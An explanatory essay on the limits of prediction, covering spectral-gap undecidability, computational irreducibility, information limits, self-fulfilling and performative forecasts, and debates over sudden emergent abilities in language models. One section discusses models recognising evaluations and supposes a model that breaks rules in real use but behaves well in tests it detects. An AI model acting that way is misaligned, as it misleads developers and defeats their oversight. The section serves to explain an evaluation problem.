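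In 2020, Bausch and colleagues extended the result to a one-dimensional chain of particles. The chain's lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running a program. If the program halts, the chain lowers its energy by dividing into many segments, each with its own copy of the run. The reductions are tiny, but they add up, and the chain has no gap. If the program never halts, the chain has a gap of at least 1.

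This design is delicate because it relies on an energy bonus and an energy penalty of exactly one half cancelling at the boundaries between segments. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add a small extra energy penalty to each boundary. However small this penalty is, segments beyond a certain length no longer offset it, so a program that halts very late has the same effect as one that never halts. The problem is then decidable, because you can find out whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length. Lucia also co-wrote the 2020 proof. The same change may not make the problem decidable in two dimensions, where the construction doesn't depend on one finely balanced term.

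Undecidability still matters for people who study finite samples, because there is no general rule for how large a piece of a material they must simulate to learn whether it has a gap. You could use such a rule to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A pattern that holds in every piece small enough to simulate may therefore fail in a larger one.

### Processes without shortcuts

Bedau's weak emergence requires a process with no shortcut, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram has claimed that such processes are everywhere. He studied *elementary cellular automata*, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules produce patterns that quickly settle down or repeat.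 Others produce patterns that look random, or structures that move and collide.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes as many steps of computation as the process itself. He thinks most of the complicated-looking rules, and many processes in nature, are irreducible. The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* that Wolfram doesn't say exactly what "as many steps" means and gives no formal proof. Ghomi tries several possible meanings and concludes that none makes a process unpredictable in the ordinary sense.

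He illustrates one of them with a population that starts as a single bacterium and doubles every generation. Here are three ways to calculate its size after n generations.

| Method | Work for n generations | Work for 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| A: add one for every bacterium that divides | 2ⁿ − 1 additions | 1,023 |
| B: double the total every generation | n doublings | 10 |
| C: calculate 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | grows like log n | 4 |

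Only C skips generations. If C didn't exist and B were the best possible method, B would be irreducible under a definition that compares how quickly the work grows with n. Ghomi adds a method B′, which also goes through every generation but does more work in each. Its work grows at the same rate as B's, so B′ is irreducible too under that definition. But B always finishes first, so you could use it to predict what B′ will produce. Even A finishes before B′ for the first several generations, although A's work grows far faster. A definition based on growth rates therefore guarantees nothing about which method is faster over any particular stretch of time.

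This argument is correct but won't help a forecaster much. B is faster than B′ only because B′ does unnecessary work, and a faster computer would give you the same advantage. Predicting twice as far ahead still takes twice as much work with B, whereas C lets you predict a thousand generations ahead with 14 multiplications.

Ghomi's better argument is that irreducibility concerns exact answers, which people rarely need. His example is finding the shortest round trip through a hundred towns. He cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to do this. The estimate is only right if the demon tries every route, because existing software can find the shortest trip on a laptop. But no known method is fast for every map, and someone who only wants a good route doesn't need one. Ghomi mentions an experiment in which an amoeba found reasonable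 routes quickly.

Prediction is also a matter of degree. The *Brier score* measures how far forecast probabilities were from what happened, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. Suppose it rains ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of those days and no rain on the other four. The one who is 60% confident in each prediction scores 0.48, and the one who is 90% confident scores 0.66. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and says 50% every day would score 0.5, which is better than the overconfident forecaster.

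Getting a good approximate answer depends on the process having a good summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summaries of all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They divided the row into groups of cells and replaced each group with a single new cell. A summary succeeded if the new cells followed a rule of their own, so that running the original and then summarising it gave the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule.

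Rule 146, for example, makes patterns that look random. But if we divide its cells into groups of three, and count a group as black only when all three cells are black, then three steps of rule 146 correspond to one step of the simpler rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step, so a row of black cells loses one from each end at every step. A row of ten black groups with white groups on both sides will therefore be gone after five steps of rule 128, or 15 of rule 146, and we can work this out without running either rule. This method doesn't predict the smaller patterns, which contain most of the apparent randomness.

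They found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules, but many of those rules were simple to begin with, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary rule they knew to be provably irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Their simplest summary of it uses the fact that the pattern white-black-white-black-white can never appear after the start. If you call a group of five cells black when it has that pattern and white otherwise, you can correctly predict that every group will be white from then on, but this gives you almost no information about the cells themselves.

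Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) got better results in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They summarised a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. When they filled in the unspecified parts of its rule in a convenient way, they found a four-state summary in which nothing ever changes. It correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. They also summarised rule 184, a toy model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty, using three colours that roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

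Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched groups of up to seven cells and found no summaries for the remaining 16 rules. They estimate that the older method would have taken about 10²⁷ years to do the same search. They did find 56 new summaries for other rules, many of them as trivial as the one for rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the 16 rules do have summaries and that the groups searched so far are too small, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

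*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes too far when it attributes irreducibility to our failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is the air in a room, which obeys a simple gas law even though its molecules move chaotically. *Prediction* (2010) uses the same example and says that a molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The gas law summarizes the air very well, but it doesn't make any molecule's path easier to predict, and not every system has such a law.

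It can also be impossible to tell in advance which systems are easy to predict. In *On the predictability of coupled automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied identical machines that all respond to a shared control rule. They found that these systems divide sharply into easy and hard to predict, depending on whether the rule stays the same when the machines' states are swapped. They also proved that no general method can determine whether a given rule has this property.

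### Missing information

All the computing power in the world won't help if the evidence doesn't determine the answer. *Fano's inequality*, which set the limit on guessing the staircase light, gives the minimum error rate. For a yes-or-no question, if e is the fraction of the time that you guess wrong, then

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ H

where H is the conditional entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain once you have the evidence.

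The left-hand side is the uncertainty about whether your guess is wrong. If someone tells you after each guess whether you got it right, you know the outcome, because there are only two possible answers. That message therefore supplies all the information you were missing, and it can't carry more than the left-hand side.

| Uncertainty that remains | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0% |
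| 0.1 bits | 1.3% |
| 0.25 bits | 4.2% |
| 0.5 bits | 11% |
| 0.75 bits | 21% |
| 1 bit | 50% |

If half a bit of uncertainty remains, any method, including those not yet invented, will be wrong at least about 11% of the time.

You can't always get the error rate down to this minimum. If the evidence is equally good every time, having half a bit of uncertainty left means your best guess is always 89% likely to be right. If the evidence instead settles the question half the time and is useless the other half, the average uncertainty is still half a bit, but you have to toss a coin in half the cases, so you are wrong 25% of the time. This is the highest error rate an ideal forecaster can have with an average of half a bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question.

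The minimum error rate depends on what you have observed. If 28 cars on the Nagoya ring were equally likely to flow or jam, someone who knew only the number of cars could do no better than a coin toss. If learning how cautious the drivers were left half a bit of uncertainty, they could perhaps reduce their error rate to 11%. Someone watching the laser scanner would already see the jam and have no uncertainty. So a proof that forecasts from particular evidence must often be wrong doesn't show that the outcome is unpredictable, because a different observation might settle it.

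You also need to know how much uncertainty remains, which is often hard to estimate. If a forecaster is wrong 30% of the time, you can't tell from the error rate alone whether they lack information or are using a bad method.

### Which limits matter in practice

Suppose a forecaster wants an approximate answer about a finite system, by a certain date, and her forecast won't affect the outcome.

Undecidability does not stop her from predicting a finite system that follows fixed rules. Such a system has a limited number of states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat forever. She could find out whether it ever reaches a given state by running it until it repeats. That might take absurdly long. Schmickl's board of 201 by 201 cells, for example, has 2⁴⁰⁴⁰¹ possible states. But if she only needs to know what happens before her deadline, she can stop the run there.

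Irreducibility may make the forecast require too much computation. If there is no shortcut and no useful summary, the forecaster has to simulate the system, and her computer may be slower than the system itself. She can often avoid this by asking a less detailed question, as with the gas in a room, but she has to find one that is easier to answer and still worth answering. For most real systems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so there may be one she hasn't found.

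Chaos limits how far ahead she can predict the system's detailed state. Her forecast time grows only with the logarithm of the tolerated error divided by the measurement error, so tolerating an error a thousand times larger adds 6.9/λ, the same as measuring a thousand times more accurately. She will usually do better to predict an average.

Missing information limits a forecaster whatever the system's size and however much computing power she has. If she can tolerate being wrong 15% of the time, half a bit of uncertainty may be acceptable, but if she must be wrong less than 11% of the time, she needs better evidence. Missing information is also one reason chaos is hard to overcome. In the example with digits, someone who has measured three digits has no information about the fourth and can predict one step further only by measuring it.

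## Can a system be predicted when it contains or reacts to the prediction?

So far we have assumed that the forecaster is outside the system and doesn't share the prediction with it. But voters read polls, traders read economic forecasts, and a stubborn person may refuse to do what someone has just predicted. People discuss these cases as self-reference, along with the quite different case of a mind that thinks about itself. Such a mind can still be as predictable as anything else, and the difficulty arises only when the subject learns of the prediction and can react to it.

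### Aunt Hillary

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) to explain how a self could arise from parts that don't have one. His main idea is the *strange loop*, which the science journalist Horgan describes as something that does something to itself, such as defining or creating itself. M. C. Escher's drawing of two hands that draw each other is an example. So is a sentence the logician Kurt Gödel constructed in 1931, which in effect means "this sentence has no proof in this system". According to Loyola Marymount University's notes on the book, the system's designers had worked hard to keep self-reference out, but any formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic has a loop like this. Hofstadter thinks human self-awareness is also a loop, and that it depends on patterns in the brain rather than on what the brain is made of.

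In "Prelude... Ant Fugue", a pair of dialogues in the book, he makes the case with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. Her friend the Anteater converses with her by reading the trails her ants make. No single ant understands anything, but ants form teams, teams form larger teams, and the largest act as symbols that stand for things in the world. The Anteater is also a surgeon who treats colonies with speech disorders by removing the defective part.

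The Anteater thinks you have to look at the symbols to understand what Aunt Hillary is doing. Tracking her ants would be like trying to follow a Dickens novel one letter at a time. The same ants had once made up a different individual, until a storm scattered them and the survivors regrouped as Aunt Hillary, so you couldn't tell from a list of the ants which of the two you were dealing with.

The book's overview, quoted by Daily Kos, gives the theme as holism versus reductionism. An illustration shows words made of smaller words, using "holism", "reductionism" and "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Hofstadter and Dennett returned to the colony in *The Mind's I*. Prospect describes reductionism there as the view that the colony is merely the sum of its parts.

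Dennett nevertheless reads the dialogue as a defence of reductionism in its proper place. That reading fits his definition of greedy reductionism. Aunt Hillary has no skyhook, because everything she does is made up of ants and their interactions. The Anteater objects only to explaining thoughts directly in terms of ants and skipping the teams in between.

None of this makes her harder to predict. If the ants follow fixed rules, an observer who simulated all of them would correctly predict her remarks, including those about herself, even if he didn't understand them.

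### The machine that does the opposite

Suppose a machine reads a slip of paper with 0 or 1 on it and prints the other digit. By noon, you have to write on the slip the digit you predict the machine will print at one o'clock. It will print the digit you didn't write, so your prediction will be wrong however much you know about the machine.

Philosophers call this a *diagonal argument*, and Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a careful account of what it shows. Let P be your prediction, A the machine's action and U₀ the state of the universe at the start. If the universe is deterministic, its laws fix both P and A:

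P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

A correct prediction also requires P = A. This is a third condition on two quantities that the laws have already fixed, so it is not guaranteed to hold. Someone outside the universe avoids this problem because her prediction, P*, is a third quantity, which she can set equal to A.

You have all the information you need here. Suppose you always write 0 on the slip when you can't find a correct answer. You then know that the machine will print 1, and you could correctly predict this in a private diary. But writing 1 on the slip would make the prediction false.

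A predictor can also be part of the same universe as the system and still predict it correctly. If the machine copied the slip instead of reversing it, either digit would be a correct prediction. Astronomers' computers pull very slightly on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore this when they calculate where Jupiter will be next year.

Some philosophers in the 1960s thought that a fast enough predictor could succeed by revising its answer at the last moment. Rummens and Cuypers reply that this works only if the predictor waits until the machine it is predicting has no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction. They therefore fix when the prediction is due.

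Keeping a prediction secret works only if the subject can't work it out. In a version of the argument that Michael Scriven published in 1965, nobody reveals the prediction, but the subject has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor, and can therefore calculate the prediction and do the opposite. A machine could not do this to an observer outside the universe, because the only thing it can access that determines her prediction is its own future action.

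### From Popper to Wolpert

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper tried to show that no predictor can fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments. In one, Popper argued that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and in another, that it can't contain enough information about itself. These are limits on what a predictor can store and measure, so someone who defends prediction in principle could assume a predictor without them.

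Popper's remaining argument used Gödel's theorem. A computer can't prove that the information it will have tomorrow is consistent, so he thought it couldn't predict today whether tomorrow it would answer the question of whether that information is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that you could build a computer that answers all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. They think Popper seems to have accepted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

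Donald MacKay, the brain researcher who popularised "nothing-buttery", took the basic point from Popper and applied it to human choice. Suppose you are about to choose between porridge and prunes, and a super-observer knows every detail of your brain. *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* argues that the observer still can't offer you an infallible prediction, because once you have read it, your brain is no longer in the state he based it on. If he adjusts the prediction to allow for this, he has to allow for the effects of the adjustment too, and so on forever. In a 1960 paper MacKay called this the "logical indeterminacy" of a free choice. But he accepted that if the brain is deterministic, the observer could predict your choice "as long as he kept quiet about it".

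MacKay wanted to show that people can be responsible for their choices even if physics determines what their brains do. His argument doesn't show this. The machine that prints the other digit can also make predictions false, and nobody holds it responsible for anything. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, if someone predicts that you will help a neighbour fix a shed and you see no good reason not to, helping as predicted doesn't make you less free.

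David Wolpert gave the argument its most general form in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He defines an *inference device* by how someone sets it up and the yes or no it then gives. A device infers a fact if, for every possible value of that fact, you can set the device up so that it is certain to answer correctly whether the fact has that value. The definition doesn't mention time, so it covers telescopes and memories as well as forecasting computers.

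Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question it can't reliably answer. You can construct one as follows:

1. Take all the states of the universe in which the device displays "yes" at noon.
2. Use the laws of physics to work out which states these become by one o'clock.
3. Ask the device, at noon, whether the universe at one o'clock will be *outside* that set.

If the device is asked whether the universe will be outside the set, it will be wrong whichever answer it displays, because "yes" puts the universe inside the set and "no" puts it outside. More computing power would not help, nor would loading the correct answer into the device in advance. The undecidable properties described by Gu and colleagues require an infinite magnet, but Wolpert's limit applies even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, as he notes in *Constraints on physical reality arising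 from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

He also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if each can be set up independently of the other. Suppose the first device is asked whether the second will answer "yes", and the second is asked whether the first will answer "no". The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Two rival investors therefore couldn't both have a computer that always correctly predicts the other's.

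Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong in "a limited sense" to think that complete knowledge of the present allows unerring prediction of the future. The sense is very limited, because the question a device can't answer correctly is about the effects of its own display, and almost nobody wants to know the answer. For any single fact, some possible device can infer it, though it may not be one that anyone could build. Wolpert says that these limits are often irrelevant to the questions people care about. He also rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction can't take account of its own effect on the person who hears it, arguing that engineers have well-established methods for dealing with such feedback.

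### Polls that change the vote

In social science, the people a prediction is about usually hear it. A newspaper report that a sound bank is about to fail can be *self-fulfilling*, because customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the report true. A forecast of heavy traffic on a road can be *self-defeating*, because it may persuade drivers to avoid the road. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves.

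Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, proved that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true if the forecaster chooses the right number.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when they think she will win comfortably, so every published point above 50 costs her half a point. If the forecaster publishes p, she gets

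v = 60 − ½(p − 50)

The forecaster needs a p that equals v, so 1.5p = 85 and p ≈ 56.7. His private forecast of 60 would be wrong if he published it.

| Published forecast | Actual vote |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 55% | 57.5% |
| 57.5% | 56.25% |
| 56.7% | 56.7% |

The first three rows show what happens if the forecaster keeps correcting for the effect of his previous forecast. MacKay thought this regress was hopeless. It never ends, but each correction is half as big as the last, so the forecasts converge on 56.7%.

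A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. If each published point above 50 lowered the candidate's vote by one and a half points, publishing 60% would produce a vote of 45%. Publishing 45% would bring the vote back to 60%, and the forecaster could alternate between the two forever. But if he published 54%, the candidate would lose 6 points and get 54%.

The proof depends on *continuity*, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote. Suppose a graph plots the actual vote against the published forecast, both from 0 to 100%. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general version of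 this fact, called a fixed-point theorem.

If the voters' reaction to a forecast has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 60% of the vote if the published figure is below 55%, and 50% otherwise. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because any figure below 55% is too low and any figure of 55% or more is too high. Real votes come in whole numbers, so even a smooth reaction has tiny jumps, but an error of about one vote hardly matters.

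A contrarian who has to choose between yes and no says no if you predict yes, and yes if you predict no, just like the machine with the slip of paper. Her answer jumps straight from one to the other, so neither prediction can be right. Allowing probabilities can help. If her chance of saying yes falls steadily from 100% to 0% as your published probability rises from 0% to 100%, you can publish 50% and be right. But if she always says no when you publish 50% or more, and always says yes when you publish less, her chance of saying yes jumps from 100% to 0% at 50%, and no published probability is right.

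Economies can also react to predictions about them. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. In the election example, he needs to know that each point in the forecast lowers the actual result by half a point, and he can't rerun the election to measure this effect.

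### Performative prediction

Juan Carlos Perdomo and his co-authors gave the problem its modern form in 2020, under the name *performative prediction*. They studied programs that make many predictions about people for others to act on. For example, a hospital might use a patient's age and smoking history to predict heart disease. Doctors then treat the patients whose predicted risk is high, so fewer of them get heart disease. A program trained on the old patients will then be wrong about the new ones. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is still the best one for the data that its own use produces, much like the forecast of 56.7%.

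Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a way to make such forecasts without assuming continuity. The forecaster makes a series of predictions, adjusting the method after seeing what follows each one. For each new prediction, the forecaster then uses a method picked at random from all those used in the series. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases, which a hospital may have.

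In a sense, this works even on the contrarian with the jump at 50%. If you toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50.1%, she will say yes about half the time, matching your forecasts of about 50%. Anyone who groups similar forecasts together will find nothing wrong, though separating them would show that she always said yes after 49.9% and no after 50.1%. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so it doesn't contradict the diagonal argument.

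Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such check and still be useless. Suppose a restaurant fills up exactly as often as the published forecast predicts, because people go where they expect others to go. If the forecast is 50% every night, the restaurant will be full on half the nights. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone guess whether tonight will be busy. A forecast of 100% would fill the restaurant every night and always be right. The forecaster is therefore choosing what happens, and he can't learn from accuracy alone whether the owner would prefer a full restaurant or the neighbours an empty one.

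*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stable predictors and argues that institutions should keep monitoring and revising the systems they use. The paper cites the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing model as a theory that "made itself true", because traders who used it moved prices towards its predictions. The objection is fair for a hospital or a market, where people's reactions will change over time. But the forecaster still has to publish a number today, and the effects of publishing a stable one at least won't make it misleading.

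### Models that recognise a test

A language model can make a forecast of its behavior wrong without seeing the forecast. Developers predict how a model will behave in use largely from how it behaves in tests. If the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in tests, the tests don't measure the behavior developers want to predict.

Current models can often recognise when they are being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model did far better than chance, though somewhat worse than people. The same year, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly one in eight conversations from an automated audit. It probably recognised tests more often than that, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. But a model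 that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error can be large. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises 90% of them, she will measure 1%. She could correct the figure if she knew how many tests it recognised, but she can't learn that by counting how often it mentions being tested. No diagonal argument rules out an accurate prediction here, though, and the model will have less to recognise if her tests are closer to the tasks that people actually give it.

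## Do the abilities of language models appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers can try to predict what a larger model will be able to do by testing several smaller ones and extrapolating from the results, but the prediction is sometimes badly wrong. On three-digit addition, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The results from the two smaller models would have given little reason to expect 80%.

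*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases like this. The paper called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, this meant small models did no better than chance on a test and large ones did much better.

One arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. The scores of Google's LaMDA models also jumped, but at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

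Another curve comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. But these curves have large gaps. In the Chinchilla family, the two largest models differ in training compute by a factor of 66, with no model between them, so the curve can't show whether the score rose suddenly or steadily in that gap.

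Researchers had already been misled by a score that stayed flat as models grew. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

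Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. They concluded that nobody could have predicted the emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true if all you have is scores near zero, but other measurements of the same small models might have helped.

### All-or-nothing scores

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

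Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under *exact match* scoring, which counts only fully correct answers, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

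On ten-token answers, a model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.8 gets an average of three more tokens right, but its exact-match score, which requires every token to be right, rises only from almost zero to 0.11. Improving from 0.8 to 0.99 corrects fewer than two more tokens on average but raises the score to 0.90. If per-token accuracy rises gradually with model size, the exact-match score will stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

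The same arithmetic makes the addition scores less surprising. If a model has to get three digits right and its errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size up to 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. These estimates are rough because errors aren't really independent. A missed carry, for example, may make two digits wrong at once. But they show that the score can jump sharply without per-digit accuracy improving any faster.

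Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, the exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. The team then re-scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens you must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved gradually.

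A small test can also make a weak ability look like no ability. A model that answers an average of one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. When the team generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. This is stronger evidence than the re-scored curves because it shows directly that small models could sometimes do what they had seemed unable to do at all. The curves cover only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which is too few to establish that a curve is smooth.

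Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed the abilities in BIG-Bench that Wei had labelled as emergent. These appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise. The 92% would mean more alongside the share of all tasks that used those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric made no difference.

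"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had better evidence for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On some tasks, LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped as the model grew. The jumps disappeared when the paper re-scored those tasks with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities the model gave and not just on its top choice.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar jumps by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters or digits without a mistake.

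These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim this.

### Does a smoother measure help?

Exact match is a sensible score for addition, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. To a customer who needs correct sums, a model that gets 80% of them right is more useful than one that gets 8% right, regardless of how much the two models differ in accuracy on individual digits.

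A gradual measure can help you predict the change, but only if you choose it before you have the larger model. BIG-Bench has dozens of metrics, so after a jump you can often find one that rose smoothly. You also have to convert your forecast into the score you care about, which magnifies your errors. Suppose you forecast that a model will get each token right 95% of the time, and the true figure is 90%. Your forecast is off by only 5 points, but on answers that require ten correct tokens, you would expect a score of about 60% and get about 35%.

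Wei and colleagues had already tried a smoother measure. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell steadily even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. But the steady fall gave no simple indication of when the scores would rise. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, and the two losses separated only at about the model size where accuracy improved. Wei and colleagues attribute the fall in both losses to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. A forecaster who watched only the loss on the correct answer could therefore have mistaken this change in probabilities for growing ability.

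*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found jumps in performance that remained when the metric was changed. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

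On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks, so anyone extrapolating from their results would have predicted no progress.

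For MMLU and C-Eval, the team replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, so it can't create a jump in the way accuracy can, but the same threshold still appeared.

The Brier score showed the threshold too, although it had also been improving before the loss reached 2.2, which seems to support Schaeffer's side. But Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task. Suppose one model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its average Brier score is 1.5. Another model gives each option 25% and scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, but the second model is no better at identifying the right option. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score could have happened this way.

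There seems to be a real threshold on at least some benchmarks, although models improve gradually once they pass it. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This fits the evidence better than a definition based on size, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that size wasn't decisive, since a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance.

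However, the figure of 2.2 depends on the text that Du's team used and on how they divided it into tokens, so it isn't universal. They also found it only by training models past it.

### The luck of the seed

Most curves in this dispute are based on one model at each size, because large models cost too much to train repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds.

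In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump, because one model might happen to fail and the next larger one succeed. With other seeds, the same researcher might have seen the jump at a different size, or a fairly steady improvement.

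Size still mattered, since no single-layer model learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers. Most models succeeded only at a much larger size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have missed the three-layer threshold and concluded that the task needed a much larger model than it did.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The models still fell into two groups, so exact match wasn't responsible for the split.

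If half of the models of a given size succeed at a task, knowing a model's size leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it will succeed. By Fano's inequality, no forecast from size alone can then be right more than half the time. If nine in ten succeed, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. A forecaster could do better by predicting the share of models that will succeed, just as one can estimate how often random boards in the Game of Life will produce a glider.

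The seed, the data and the training program together almost entirely determine the outcome, so the missing bit isn't a sign of strong emergence. But nobody knows how to work out the outcome from them without running the training.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Training hundreds of them would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained 80 copies of each model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the smaller model split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. All the copies of the larger model scored around 25% or more.

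Since guessing scores 25%, the copies near zero weren't answering with a valid option. The split therefore largely reflected whether a copy had learned the format of a multiple-choice test, which is much less to learn than law or history. Randomising the last layers of a finished model may also produce a different amount of variation than training from scratch with a new seed.

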